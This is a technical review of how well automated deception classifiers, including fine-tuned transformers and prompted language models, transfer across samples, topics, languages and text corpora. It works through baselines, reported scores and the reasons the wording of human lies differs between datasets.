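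If liars give themselves away through guilt or fear, lies in games may be harder to detect because players have less reason to feel either. Players also get a lot of practice at lying. De Ruiter and Kachergis suggest that this experience and the slow pace of forum games may explain why the cues they measured were so weak. Some useful cues are specific to the game. In Diplomacy, mentions of contested places such as Budapest and Sevastopol were associated with lies, and mentions of safer places such as Berlin with truths. These associations don't help a classifier judge an email from a supplier.

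On the other hand, Diplomacy players decide for themselves whom to deceive and when, they have to keep the trust of people they will negotiate with again, and they lose something if a lie fails. In these respects, they resemble a business partner who plans to break an agreement more than a worker paid a dollar to invent a hotel review does. De Ruiter and Kachergis note that even the players' practice at lying may be realistic, because many of the liars one would want to catch are repeat offenders.

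Whether the rules allow lying may matter less than what the liar is trying to hide. A mafioso hides membership of a group and a Diplomacy player hides a plan. Neither has to invent an experience, as the writer of a fake review does, so their lies might differ from fake reviews even if the games forbade lying. To test this directly, researchers could have the same people negotiate under rules that allow lying and under rules that punish it, then check whether a classifier trained on lies told under the first set of rules can detect lies told under the second.

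## Testing a classifier on new samples, topics, corpora and languages

A classifier may be tested on texts that differ from its training texts only in who wrote them, or in nearly everything. Researchers have tested classifiers at several points in this range, and performance mostly falls as the new texts become less like the training texts. But the size of the drop is easy to misinterpret, because a score also depends on the share of lies in the test set and on how hard the new texts are for any classifier.

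### A new sample for the same task

The mildest test is to repeat the data collection with new people. *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions* (Kleinberg, van der Toolen et al., 2018) did this with statements about weekend plans. Participants on Prolific either described a real plan or pretended to be planning an activity the researchers had assigned them. Everyone first read a long, detailed example statement on another subject, because some psychologists expect such an example to draw more detail from honest people than from liars. The researchers trained a linear support vector machine on LIWC measures for 80 per cent of the statements, and it labelled 80.65 per cent of the rest correctly.

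Kleinberg and colleagues then recruited 385 new people and ran the same classifier on their statements. It classified 61.3 per cent of the statements correctly, and 63.1 per cent of those by the 187 people who had read the example, as in the first sample. They warn that without the second sample they would have exaggerated the accuracy by more than 25 per cent (the first sample's 80.65 per cent is 28 per cent higher than 63.1).

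Both lower figures are clearly better than chance, and the drop probably makes the classifier look more dependent on its first sample than it was. The 80.65 per cent figure is 25 correct labels out of 31, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 93 per cent. It was the best of four results, one for each combination of two feature sets and past or future weekends. The other three were between 61 and 75 per cent, and the best of several noisy results tends to be too high.

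The instructions changed as well. In the first experiment, liars received an activity with an added detail, such as a party with friends at a favourite pub, while honest participants received only the activity. A classifier could therefore learn to treat mentions of people and places as signs of lying. In the second experiment, everyone received only the activity. Kleinberg and colleagues trained and tested a new classifier on the second sample alone, and it was right 67.1 per cent of the time. The old classifier was only about six points less accurate on that sample.

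### A new topic

In *The Lie Detector*, Mihalcea and Strapparava (2009) ran one of the earliest tests across topics. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to argue for their real view on abortion or the death penalty, and then for the opposite view. For a third topic, workers described their best friend, and then someone they couldn't stand as if that person were their best friend. Each topic had about 100 truths and 100 lies. The researchers compared ten-fold cross-validation within each topic with training on two topics and testing on the third. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

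| Test topic | Naive Bayes, same topic | Naive Bayes, other two topics | Support vector machine, same topic | Support vector machine, other two topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 70.0 | 62.0 | 67.5 | 61.0 |
| Death penalty | 67.4 | 58.7 | 65.9 | 58.7 |
| Best friend | 75.0 | 58.7 | 77.0 | 53.6 |
| Average | 70.8 | 59.8 | 70.1 | 57.8 |

Mihalcea and Strapparava concluded that the classifiers rely on clues to deception that are not tied to a topic. The averages support some transfer between topics, but the accuracy of 53.6 per cent on 200 descriptions of friends is consistent with guessing. That test also changes the kind of lie, because the classifiers train only on reversed political opinions and are then tested on lies about feelings towards a person. When the test topic is abortion or the death penalty, the training data include the other of the two, which shares a vocabulary of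 life and killing.

A cue can also work across topics without having much to do with dishonesty. Workers always wrote the truth first and the lie second, so they may have put less effort into the lie. In a later collection that used the same order, lies averaged 62 words and truths 81.

Writing order cannot fully explain why lies are shorter, because they were also shorter in a study where each person wrote only one text per topic. In *Automatic Detection of Cross-language Verbal Deception*, Capuozzo, Lauriola and colleagues (2020) collected opinions on five topics from 500 people in the United States and 335 in Italy. The American texts appear to be the English part of DecOp. Everyone wrote about all five topics, honestly on some and falsely on others. The English lies averaged 49 words, compared with 63 for the truths. People may have less to say for a view they don't hold.

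Capuozzo and colleagues trained on four topics and tested on the fifth. When the features were words and word pairs, the average F1 for the Italian texts fell from 79.8 per cent within a topic to 72.6 across topics. For English opinions about abortion, it fell from 67.3 to 56.8. On those same opinions, a combination of words, parts of speech, function words and four simple cues fell less, from 75.6 to 72.6. Calling every text truthful, or every text deceptive, would give about 67, so even the better cross-topic scores are only moderately good.

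The same people wrote the training and test texts in this experiment, but recognising them would not have helped the classifier. Anyone who lied about abortion also lied about migration and told the truth about euthanasia and gay marriage, so a person's texts on the other topics had the opposite label to their test text at least as often as the same label.

### A new country

*Cross-cultural Deception Detection* (Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea, 2014) reuses the three topics of the 2009 study with writers from the United States, India and Mexico. The Americans and Indians wrote in English on Mechanical Turk. The Mexicans wrote in Spanish, and the researchers had to recruit them through personal contacts, which brought in fewer texts. To apply classifiers trained on English words to the Mexican essays, Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea machine-translated the English training texts into Spanish. They also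 used LIWC categories as features, since these are the same in the English and Spanish versions of LIWC.

The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over the three topics. The last column is for a classifier trained on the words of essays from the test country.

| Training and test countries | Words | All LIWC categories | LIWC's linguistic categories | Words, trained on the test country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
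| United States to India | 56.0 | 55.1 | 59.6 | 54.7 |
| India to United States | 54.1 | 52.5 | 60.9 | 65.5 |
| United States to Mexico | 62.1 | 61.3 | 64.9 | 58.0 |
| India to Mexico | 57.8 | 54.7 | 59.3 | 58.0 |

In the first and third rows, American essays were better training data than local ones. This is poor evidence of how similar lying is in the three countries, because a classifier trained on fewer than 200 essays about one topic is weak. The one trained on Indian essays was barely better than guessing.

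The linguistic categories, such as pronouns and negations, did best in every row. Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea see this as a promising way to reuse data from one language in another. However, they describe their LIWC features as total counts rather than percentages, so a longer essay would score higher in nearly every category. Truths were longer than lies in this collection, so the classifiers may have transferred little more than a tendency to label long essays as truthful.

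Their tests across topics are even harder to interpret. Accuracy on American essays about abortion rose from 63.75 per cent when the classifier was trained on the same topic to 80.36 per cent when it was trained on the other two. The researchers attribute the rise to the larger training set, but in 2009 the same design had given only about 61 per cent. The two scores also don't seem to come from the same set of essays, because 63.75 per cent fits 102 correct answers out of 160, but no whole number out of 160 gives 80.36 per cent. In the same table, the Mexican LIWC scores for abortion and the death penalty are identical in all five columns, which suggests a copying mistake.

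### A new language

Capuozzo and colleagues tested classifiers across languages by training on Italian opinions about a topic and testing on English opinions about the same topic, then doing the reverse. They used only four features: word count, average sentence length, vocabulary variety and the number of "exclusive" words such as "but". These come from the theory that lying takes more mental effort and so simplifies language. Three of the four differed in the expected direction in both languages, while vocabulary was slightly more varied in lies. They concluded that the features are useful for detecting deception across languages.

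Even when a cue differs between lies and truths in the same direction in two languages, a classifier trained on one language may use the wrong cutoff for the other. The average Italian lie has 40 words and the average Italian truth 46, so a sensible cutoff is about 43. The average English lie has 49 words and would be classified as truthful. The difference between languages is larger for exclusive words, which average about 7 per text in Italian and less than one in English, presumably because of how the word list was translated. AUC avoids this problem because it measures only whether truths rank above lies. Capuozzo and colleagues reported it alongside F1 for the cross-language tests.

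There was also not much skill to transfer. Within Italian, the four features had an F1 of exactly 68.63 per cent on both euthanasia and gay marriage, with no variation between folds. For each of these topics, 175 of the 335 opinions were truthful, and calling all of them truthful gives an F1 for the truthful label of

2 × 175 / (335 + 175) = 0.6863

The classifier had evidently labelled every opinion truthful. Capuozzo and colleagues counted such scores as successes because they compared them with 50 per cent.

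Papantoniou and colleagues studied 11 datasets in five languages from six countries. They found some cues that were fairly consistent within a language, but concluded that no single approach would work for all cultures and languages.

### Five domains

The tests so far kept the same kind of task. Panda and Levitan (2023), in *Deception Detection Within and Across Domains*, compared five collections that have much less in common:

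- 980 news articles, half of them fakes that crowd workers wrote in a journalistic style
- 7,168 one-sentence truths and lies on any subject
- 400 American essays from the cross-cultural collection
- the 1,600 positive and negative hotel reviews of Ott and colleagues
- 12,791 short statements, mostly by politicians, with ratings from the fact-checking website PolitiFact

The last collection does not fit the definition of deception well, because a politician may believe a false statement. Panda and Levitan also counted statements that PolitiFact rated "half true" as deceptive.

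They set aside a fifth of each collection for testing and trained several types of classifier on the rest. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of BERT with all its layers fine-tuned. Each row is a training collection and each column a test collection, so the in-domain scores are on the diagonal.

| Trained on | News | One-sentence statements | Essays | Hotel reviews | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
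| News | 78.6 | 51.8 | 50.0 | 57.2 | 62.0 |
| One-sentence statements | 47.4 | 64.2 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 58.1 |
| Essays | 56.6 | 50.4 | 61.3 | 45.6 | 50.1 |
| Hotel reviews | 52.0 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 90.9 | 45.3 |
| PolitiFact | 50.0 | 50.4 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 67.4 |
| Calling every text deceptive | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.8 |

The first four test sets are evenly divided between truths and lies. On these, BERT averaged 73.8 per cent when the training data came from the same collection and 50.3 per cent when it came from another. A logistic regression using single words fell from 67.2 to 49.9 per cent. Some pairs of training and test collections scored slightly above chance and others slightly below, as one would expect from guessing. The essay test set has only 80 texts, so its scores are especially noisy.

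Accuracy on PolitiFact should be compared with 65 per cent, the score for calling every test statement deceptive. BERT's in-domain accuracy was 67.4 per cent, less than three points higher, so it had little advantage to lose in transfer. Panda and Levitan note that training on news gave the best transfer to PolitiFact, and suggest that the shared political content helped, but the resulting accuracy of 62.0 per cent is still below 65. The logistic regression trained on hotel reviews scored 36 per cent on PolitiFact, close to the 35 per cent that a program would score by calling every statement truthful.

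Panda and Levitan compared training only a new output layer on BERT, with its other layers frozen, and fine-tuning all its layers. They conclude that full fine-tuning improves transfer, but on the four balanced test sets the average transfer accuracy was 50.7 per cent with the layers frozen and 50.3 per cent with all of them fine-tuned. Fine-tuning helped a great deal on texts from the training domain. After BERT was trained on hotel reviews, its internal representations of the reviews formed two clusters, and about 80 per cent of the texts in each cluster came from one class. Its representations of texts from the other four collections did not separate in this way.

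### Fourteen corpora tested against each other

In the largest test of this kind, Velutharambath and Klinger merged 14 English corpora into a collection of 164,085 texts. The table shows its contents. The share of deceptive texts in the Boulder corpus comes from the original paper, for reasons given below. The last column applies the formula 2*p*/(1 + *p*) from the first section.

| Corpus | Texts | Deceptive (per cent) | F1 from calling every text deceptive |
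|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff the Listener (stories from a radio quiz) | 753 | 66.7 | 0.80 |
| Diplomacy (private messages) | 17,289 | 5.1 | 0.10 |
| Mafiascum (a player's posts in one game) | 9,676 | 23.1 | 0.38 |
| Box of Lies (spoken statements) | 501 | 79.8 | 0.89 |
| Miami University database (talk about liked and disliked people) | 320 | 50.0 | 0.67 |
| Real-life trials | 121 | 50.4 | 0.67 |
| Cross-cultural essays (United States and India) | 1,200 | 50.0 | 0.67 |
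| DecOp (opinions) | 2,500 | 50.0 | 0.67 |
| Boulder (reviews of hotels and electronics) | 1,492 | 69.8 | 0.82 |
| DeRev 2014 (book reviews) | 236 | 50.0 | 0.67 |
| DeRev 2018 (book reviews) | 3,104 | 50.0 | 0.67 |
| Hotel reviews of Ott and colleagues | 1,600 | 50.0 | 0.67 |
| Online reviews linked to manipulation campaigns | 118,125 | 14.1 | 0.25 |
| One-sentence statements | 7,168 | 50.0 | 0.67 |

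Velutharambath and Klinger fine-tuned RoBERTa on each corpus and tested it on all 14, which gives 14 in-domain results and 182 transfer results. They divided every test corpus into the same ten parts for both kinds of test so that the scores would be comparable. They did not adjust the training settings to individual corpora, so specialised studies may report better in-domain scores. Their main measure was F1 for the deceptive label.

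For most corpora, a classifier trained on the same corpus did best. The exceptions were the trials, the Miami database and the one-sentence statements, where a classifier trained on another corpus did better by a negligible 0.04. Classifiers transferred comparatively well between corpora of the same kind, such as the two sets of opinion essays or of book reviews, and poorly between different kinds. The researchers also found no cue in the wording that was consistent across the corpora. They concluded that generalising to other domains and dissimilar corpora remains difficult even for a pre-trained model.

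The result for the book reviews may be too favourable. The two DeRev corpora share 62 reviews, more than a quarter of the smaller one, and Velutharambath and Klinger do not mention removing them before training on one corpus and testing on the other. The 2018 training data may therefore have included many of the 2014 test reviews.

Much of the remaining pattern could come from how often each classifier uses the label "deceptive". If a classifier labels texts at random and calls a share *q* of them deceptive, and a share *p* really are, its expected F1 is approximately

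F1 = 2*pq* / (*p* + *q*)

This is the harmonic mean of the two shares. The classifiers trained on Diplomacy, Mafiascum and the online reviews tended to call everything honest, so *q*, and therefore F1, was close to zero. So F1 scores can differ widely between pairs of corpora even if none of the classifiers can tell truths from lies.

### The hotel and Boulder reviews

Velutharambath and Klinger single out the hotel reviews and the Boulder corpus as an example of comparatively good transfer. A classifier trained on the hotel reviews had an F1 of 0.76 on the Boulder corpus, and one trained on the Boulder corpus had an F1 of 0.66 on the hotel reviews.

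The second score is no better than calling every hotel review deceptive, which gives 0.67. This is a plausible result for a classifier trained mostly on deceptive reviews, but F1 alone does not prove that it learned nothing. A classifier that catches 60 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 22 per cent of the honest reviews also has an F1 of 0.66, with a balanced accuracy of 0.69. The paper's appendix also reports accuracy and F1 for the truthful label, and a reader needs one of these to tell such a classifier from one that calls every review deceptive.

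The right baseline for the first score depends on how many Boulder reviews are deceptive. Of the 1,492 reviews, 451 are truthful and 1,041 are lies or inventions. Velutharambath and Klinger describe the truthful count correctly in their text but reverse the two counts in their table. In the corpus's catalogue entry, *Boulder Lies and Truth* (Salvetti, 2014), "deceptive" applies only to the inventions, so users have to combine two of the corpus's labels to separate honest reviews from dishonest ones.

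With 1,041 deceptive reviews, labelling every review deceptive gives an F1 of 0.82, so 0.76 is below the baseline. Labelling a random 83 per cent of the reviews deceptive would also score about 0.76. With only 451 deceptive reviews, the baseline would be 0.46 and 0.76 would be impressive.

Most likely, neither direction shows any transfer. The labels may have been reversed in the experiment and not just in the table, but then a classifier trained on fake hotel reviews would have to be very good at picking out the honest Boulder reviews and calling them deceptive. That is hard to believe, because Salvetti and colleagues reached only about 64 per cent when separating truths from inventions within the corpus.

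### Training on one corpus or on all but one

The tests above follow two designs. In a one-to-one design, a researcher trains on one corpus and tests on another, as Velutharambath and Klinger did. In a leave-one-out design, the researcher trains on all but one part of the data and tests on the part left out, as Mihalcea and Strapparava did with topics. The two designs give different information, so their scores are not interchangeable.

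One-to-one results are relevant to someone who has a classifier for hotel reviews and wants to use it on something else. They also show which pairs of corpora are compatible. But each classifier learns from only one source, with all its confounds. Someone who has all the existing data and faces a new kind of text can look at leave-one-out results instead. Training on several sources may help, because a confound in one corpus may be absent or reversed in another.

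In leave-one-out training, one large corpus can dominate the training data. If a researcher held out the hotel reviews and trained on the rest of the 14 corpora, 73 per cent of the training texts would be online reviews from a single corpus. The classifier would mostly learn from that corpus unless the researcher sampled the others more often. The researcher also has to leave out corpora closely related to the target. For example, DeRev 2014 doesn't count as a new corpus if DeRev 2018 remains in the training data.

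Training on more sources doesn't necessarily help, either. When Panda and Levitan trained BERT on all five of their collections, its accuracy on hotel reviews fell from 90.9 to 72.2 per cent. They suspect that the signs of deception in different domains conflict. The result suggests that the same conflict could hurt leave-one-out training, although this was not a transfer test, because the training data included hotel reviews.

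### Reporting a transfer gap

The usual way to describe a failure of transfer is to compare the in-domain score with the score on new texts, as in "from 81 to 61 per cent". Two more numbers are needed to interpret this. One is the score of a trivial method on the new texts, such as giving every text the same label. The other is the score of a classifier trained on the target, which serves as a rough ceiling. The total drop then has two parts:

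source score − transfer score = (source score − target-trained score) + (target-trained score − transfer score)

The first part measures how much harder the new texts are for a classifier trained on them. The second measures how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is trained on other texts instead. The table applies this breakdown to some of the tests above and to the Yelp experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

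| Test | Source score | Target-trained score | Transfer score | Trivial baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend plans, first sample to second | 80.7 | 67.1 | 61.3 | 50.4 |
| American to Indian essays, words | 65.5 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 50.0 |
| Paid hotel fakes to Yelp hotels, words and word pairs | 88.8 | 64.4 | 53.1 | 50.0 |
| Hotel reviews to news, BERT | 90.9 | 78.6 | 52.0 | 50.0 |

On Yelp, accuracy fell by 35.7 points, but 24.4 of these reflect how hard Yelp's reviews or labels are even for a classifier trained on them. The other 11.3 points are due to training on the paid fakes. From hotel reviews to news, accuracy fell by a similar 38.9 points, but 26.6 of these came from training on hotel reviews instead of news. For the weekend plans, training on other texts lowered accuracy by only 5.8 points, and the classifier kept about two-thirds of the advantage over guessing that a classifier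 trained on the plans had.

The target-trained score is only a rough upper limit on the transfer score. With little training data it can be lower than the transfer score, as happened with the Indian essays. It can also be too high if the target corpus has confounds. A classifier trained on news scored 57.2 per cent on the hotel reviews, 33.7 points less than one trained on those reviews. But the hotel-trained classifier can use differences between Mechanical Turk workers and TripAdvisor users, which do not help detect lies elsewhere. Part of the gap therefore exists because the news-trained classifier had not learned this confound, not because it failed to recognise deception.

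## Why the wording of lies differs from one corpus to the next

Confounds from data collection explain part of the poor transfer, but even a classifier trained on data without them would transfer only if lies differed from truths in the same way everywhere. Psychological theories predict how lies differ from truths, and there is now enough data to check whether those predictions hold across corpora.

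### What the theories predict

Velutharambath and colleagues summarise the three ideas behind most cues to lying. Lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, so lies should be shorter and simpler, with fewer contrasting words such as "but" and "except". Liars distance themselves from what they say, so they should use "I" less and "he", "she" and "they" more. Memories of real events contain more sights, sounds, places and times than inventions do, so lies should contain fewer of these details.

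*Are computers effective lie detectors?* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) pooled 44 studies that used software to measure a total of 79 cues. On average, liars' wording showed more signs of mental effort, more negative emotion and more distance from events, with fewer sensory words and fewer words about thinking. Truth-tellers used slightly more words expressing uncertainty, the opposite of what was predicted, according to Hauch's dissertation, *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues* (2015), which contains the analysis.

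The theories predicted most of the directions correctly, but the average effect was small. By the usual convention, a small effect is a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations between the average lie and the average truth. If a cue with this gap follows bell curves of equal width in both groups, a classifier that uses only that cue is right about 54 per cent of the time. But ten independent cues of this size, added with equal weights, widen the gap to 10 × 0.2 / √10 = 0.63 standard deviations and raise accuracy to 62 per cent.

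This only works if the cues keep their direction in a new corpus. If three of the ten reverse, the gap shrinks to 0.25 standard deviations and the accuracy falls to 55 per cent. If five reverse, the classifier does no better than chance.

The meta-analysis gives some reason to expect the wording of lies to differ between corpora. Most of the effects varied with factors including the type of event, the writer's personal involvement and motivation, whether the story was pleasant or unpleasant, how much the liar interacted with someone else, and whether people spoke or wrote. They also varied with the computer program used and with whether the study had been published. The difference between published and unpublished studies is worrying because it can mean that journals prefer large effects. Hauch concluded that such programs were still far from ready for real cases.

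Individual studies sometimes contradict a theory. In *Truth or lie*, false statements were more concrete than true ones, although in theory invented accounts should be vaguer than remembered ones. Lying did seem to simplify the statements, but mainly in vocabulary rather than syntax.

### Cues that change direction

Velutharambath and Klinger calculated how strongly various features of wording correlate with honesty in each of their 14 corpora. The table shows some of these correlations. A positive number means the feature goes with truth, and a negative one means it goes with deception. *Bluff the Listener* is a radio quiz in which panellists tell one true story and two invented ones.

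| Cue | Predicted to go with | Hotel reviews | Book reviews, 2014 | Cross-cultural essays | *Bluff the Listener* | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | Truth | −0.33 | 0.39 | 0.13 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| "He" and "she" | Deception | −0.01 | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Number of words | Truth | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.21 | 0.06 |
| Words about thinking | Truth | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.02 | 0.17 | −0.28 |
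| Full stops | No prediction | 0.24 | 0.26 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.06 |

"He" and "she" come closest to a general cue. They correlate with deception in most of the 14 corpora, and their largest correlation with truthfulness is only 0.04. But even the −0.18 in the trials corresponds to an accuracy of only about 57 per cent, using the conversion given earlier for evenly divided corpora. It is also barely distinguishable from zero, because there are only 121 clips.

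The use of "I" is much less consistent across corpora. Velutharambath and Klinger count eight corpora in which it is associated with deception, contrary to the distancing theory, and name two exceptions, the cross-cultural essays and DeRev. (They attribute the 0.39 to the 2018 version of DeRev in their text but list it under the 2014 version in their table.) DecOp is probably a third exception, since Velutharambath and colleagues later report a correlation of 0.30 there. Two habits that have little to do with distancing may explain the difference. People who write what they really think about abortion may have more reason to write "I believe", whereas people inventing a hotel stay may use "I" to seem credible, as Ott and colleagues suggested.

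A classifier that uses only the rate of "I" illustrates how such a reversal affects transfer. In the hotel reviews, the correlation of −0.33 means that the average rate of "I" is 0.70 standard deviations higher in fake reviews than in real ones. If the rates in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best rule is to call a review deceptive when its rate is above the midpoint between the two averages. This rule is right 64 per cent of the time.

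In the 2014 book reviews, the correlation of 0.39 corresponds to a gap of 0.85 standard deviations, with the honest reviews higher. A rule trained on these reviews would be right 66 per cent of the time, but it would be the opposite of the hotel rule. If the cutoff from the hotel reviews falls halfway between the averages for honest and fake book reviews, the hotel rule is right only 34 per cent of the time. With any other cutoff it is right more often, but always less than 50 per cent of the time, because a fake book review is less likely than an honest one to exceed the cutoff. The classifier therefore does worse than chance on book reviews, even though it learned a real difference in its training data.

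### A limit on the error in a new domain

Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a general result about transfer in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). Let *h* be a classifier, *ε*_S(*h*) its error rate in the source domain, where it was trained, and *ε*_T(*h*) its error rate in the target domain. Then

*ε*_T(*h*) ≤ *ε*_S(*h*) + ½*d* + *λ*

Of all the rules that the classifier could have learned, the best single rule for both domains, *h**, is the one whose errors in the two domains have the smallest sum. The term *λ* is that sum. The term ½*d* measures how different the texts in the two domains look to such rules. Any two rules disagree at some rate on source texts and at some rate on target texts, and ½*d* is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of rules.

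The proof takes three steps:

1. If *h* is wrong about a target text, then either *h** is wrong about it too or the two rules disagree. The target error of *h* is therefore at most *ε*_T(*h**) plus their rate of disagreement on target texts.
2. This rate of disagreement is at most ½*d* higher than the rate on source texts.
3. On source texts, the two rules can only disagree if one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most *ε*_S(*h*) + *ε*_S(*h**).

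Adding these up gives the bound, since *λ* = *ε*_S(*h**) + *ε*_T(*h**).

The bound separates two kinds of change between corpora. One is a change in vocabulary. A classifier trained on hotel reviews may have learned that "bathroom" is a sign of honesty, but phone reviews hardly ever mention bathrooms. Such differences in vocabulary make *d* large. But *λ* could still be small, because a single rule might work for both corpora, such as treating practical details about the product as a sign of honesty.

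The other is a change in what a cue means, as with "I". Suppose the overall distribution of "I" is the same in the hotel and book reviews, so that *d* is zero for rules based on this word. The hotel rule has an error of 0.36 on its own corpus, but *λ* is about 0.97, because any rule that does well on one corpus does badly on the other. The upper bound on the target error is then about 1.3, which is no restriction, since an error rate can't exceed 1.

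Of these two changes, *d* is easier to notice in practice. It can be estimated from unlabelled texts from the new domain, for example by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart, while estimating *λ* requires labelled lies from both domains.

Cues can change meaning even between corpora with similar vocabulary. Velutharambath and Klinger measured the similarity of their corpora by comparing the frequencies of words and of three-character sequences. The two DeRev corpora had a similarity of 0.87, among the highest. But the correlation between "I" and honesty is 0.39 in the older corpus and −0.16 in the newer one, while the correlation for LIWC's analytical style score changes from −0.25 to 0.23. Reviews that seem to be mislabelled in the merged version of the newer corpus may explain these reversals. However, a change in how people assigned the labels affects a classifier in the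 same way as a change in how people lie.

### DeFaBel: arguing for claims one does not believe

Velutharambath and colleagues built DeFaBel, a set of three corpora, to find out which cues to deception remain when truthful and deceptive texts are otherwise as similar as possible. The texts are short essays that argue for a factual claim, such as "camels store water in their humps". An essay counts as deceptive if its writer does not believe the claim.

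To find suitable claims, the researchers chose 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. They asked German participants what they believed and kept the 30 questions on which opinions varied most.

For the first German corpus, 171 people wrote essays in favour of claims the researchers had assigned, and reported afterwards whether they believed the claims. This produced 643 deceptive and 388 truthful essays. Some of these labels could be wrong, because people who argue for a claim may come to believe it, or say that they do, to avoid feeling inconsistent.

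In the second version, the researchers therefore asked about beliefs first. Each participant saw five pairs of opposing claims, picked the claim they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and gave reasons for it. They then wrote one essay arguing for this claim and one arguing for its opposite, in random order. To raise the stakes, the researchers said they would post the essays in a public forum and pay a bonus for convincing ones, although everyone received the bonus. This produced 968 essays in German and 804 in English, half of them deceptive. The same people wrote both kinds of essay, on the same topics and with nearly the same instructions, so most of the usual confounds are absent.

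The researchers tested more than 50 features of wording in each corpus, and none had a statistically significant correlation with honesty. The largest correlations were 0.09 in either direction. A single feature with that correlation would allow an accuracy of about 54 per cent.

This doesn't quite prove that the cues are absent, because the researchers corrected for the large number of features they tested, which makes faint effects easy to miss.

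In the English DeFaBel corpus, a correlation had to reach about 0.12 to be significant. In the comparison corpus of 7,168 one-sentence statements, correlations of only 0.04 were significant because the corpus is so much larger. Counting significant cues therefore makes the two corpora look more different than they are. DecOp is a fairer comparison, with several correlations above 0.2.

The faint differences in DeFaBel also don't support the theories. Deceptive essays were slightly longer than truthful ones in all three corpora, but the theory of mental effort predicts that lies will be shorter, as they were in both sets of opinion essays.

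The classifiers did no better. The table gives their accuracies in per cent on topics absent from training. Logistic regression used the features of wording. The transformers were a large version of RoBERTa for English and an equivalent for German. Mistral 7B, a small language model, received instructions but no training examples.

| Corpus | Always the most common label | Logistic regression | Fine-tuned transformer | Mistral 7B |
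|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFaBel, first German version | 57 | 58 | 57 | 45 |
| DeFaBel, second German version | 50 | 53 | 55 | 46 |
| DeFaBel, English | 50 | 50 | 53 | 51 |
| DecOp | 50 | 74 | 78 | 62 |
| Cross-cultural essays | 50 | 59 | 62 | 49 |
| Plans for the coming week | 55 | 62 | 70 | 57 |
| One-sentence statements | 51 | 58 | 72 | 71 |

The English DeFaBel test set has only 150 essays, so an accuracy of 53 per cent could easily be due to chance. On the first German version, the transformer labelled every essay deceptive. In cross-validation on the larger training sets, accuracy on the two newer corpora was between 46 and 54 per cent, even though the classifiers could have learned from those sets which side of each claim people tend to believe.

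### Language models that judge the claim instead of the writer

Velutharambath and colleagues also prompted Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o-mini, explaining that a writer can hold false beliefs and that intention matters more than factual accuracy. The four language models still classified nearly all the English test essays as truthful, and detected only 4 to 15 per cent of the deceptive ones.

The researchers then tried more detailed instructions, labelled examples, and prompts for step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning made the smaller models classify more essays as deceptive, but not more accurately. Apart from one prompt that led a model to classify every essay as deceptive, the best scores on DeFaBel were between 0.53 and 0.57. Larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, were not much better and again classified most essays as truthful. These models date from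 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so a newer model might detect something they missed.

To find out why the models failed, the researchers grouped the short reasons Mistral generated for its wrong answers. When it labeled a truthful text deceptive, the most common reason was that the text misrepresented facts or science. When it labeled a deceptive essay truthful, the reason was often that the claims were accurate or that expressing a personal belief was a sign of sincerity. These stated reasons may not be what produced the answers, but they fit the pattern of Mistral's mistakes.

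Of four essays about camels, for example, two argue that the humps store fat, which is true, and two argue that they store water, which is false. In each pair, one writer believed the claim and the other did not. Mistral labeled all four truthful and described each as accurate. Its labels apparently depended only on whether the claim sounded plausible, not on whether it was true.

Good fact-checking would not solve the task either. Suppose a program knows whether every claim is true, and labels essays for true claims honest and essays for false claims deceptive. In the second version of DeFaBel, it would be right about both of a writer's essays if the writer's belief is correct, and wrong about both otherwise. Its accuracy would equal the share of writers with correct beliefs.

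### Whether DeFaBel had anything to detect

People writing a false essay on camels have little reason to feel nervous, since they lose nothing if a reader doubts them and the researchers asked them to argue against their own beliefs. Velutharambath and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to lies with serious consequences. They suggest that arguing well takes the same skills whether or not the writer believes the claim, so a liar may write just like a debater.

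Low stakes can't be the whole explanation, because the comparison corpora also have low stakes and classifiers did much better on most of them. A more specific objection is that DeFaBel tests only some of the theories. An essay about camels doesn't describe anything the writer remembers, so there is no reason for false essays to contain fewer remembered details. The writer may also have little to distance themselves from. The mental effort theory does apply, but arguing against a belief about camels may not be very hard. DeFaBel is therefore good evidence about persuasive writing but weak evidence about false alibis or invented hotel stays.

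Higher stakes don't guarantee that lies will contain the predicted cues. *A Personal Model of Trumpery* compared factually correct and incorrect tweets by Donald Trump. The incorrect ones contained more negative emotion, as expected, but they were also longer and had more contrasting words, while the theory of mental effort predicts shorter text with fewer such words. They also contained more words of both doubt and certainty. The study doesn't establish whether he believed the incorrect tweets, so it can't separate lies from mistakes.

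### Lies inside mostly true accounts

In most of the corpora so far, a deceptive text counts as deceptive throughout, but only about a third of the words in the false accounts that Loconte and Kleinberg collected were lies. Each of the 1,042 writers also gave a true account of the same event, such as a job interview or a speeding fine. The false version had to bring them some advantage, and they could win £50 for a credible lie. Afterwards, they marked the false passages, which averaged five per account. Over a third of the lies drew on the writer's own past experiences.

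Mixing truth into a deceptive text weakens any cue. If two-thirds of the text is worded like the truth, the average gap between lies and truths shrinks to a third of its size. An accuracy of 79 per cent on wholly invented texts corresponds to a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations. If the false passages are worded like other lies and the spread stays the same, a third of that gap, 0.54 standard deviations, would allow an accuracy of 61 per cent.

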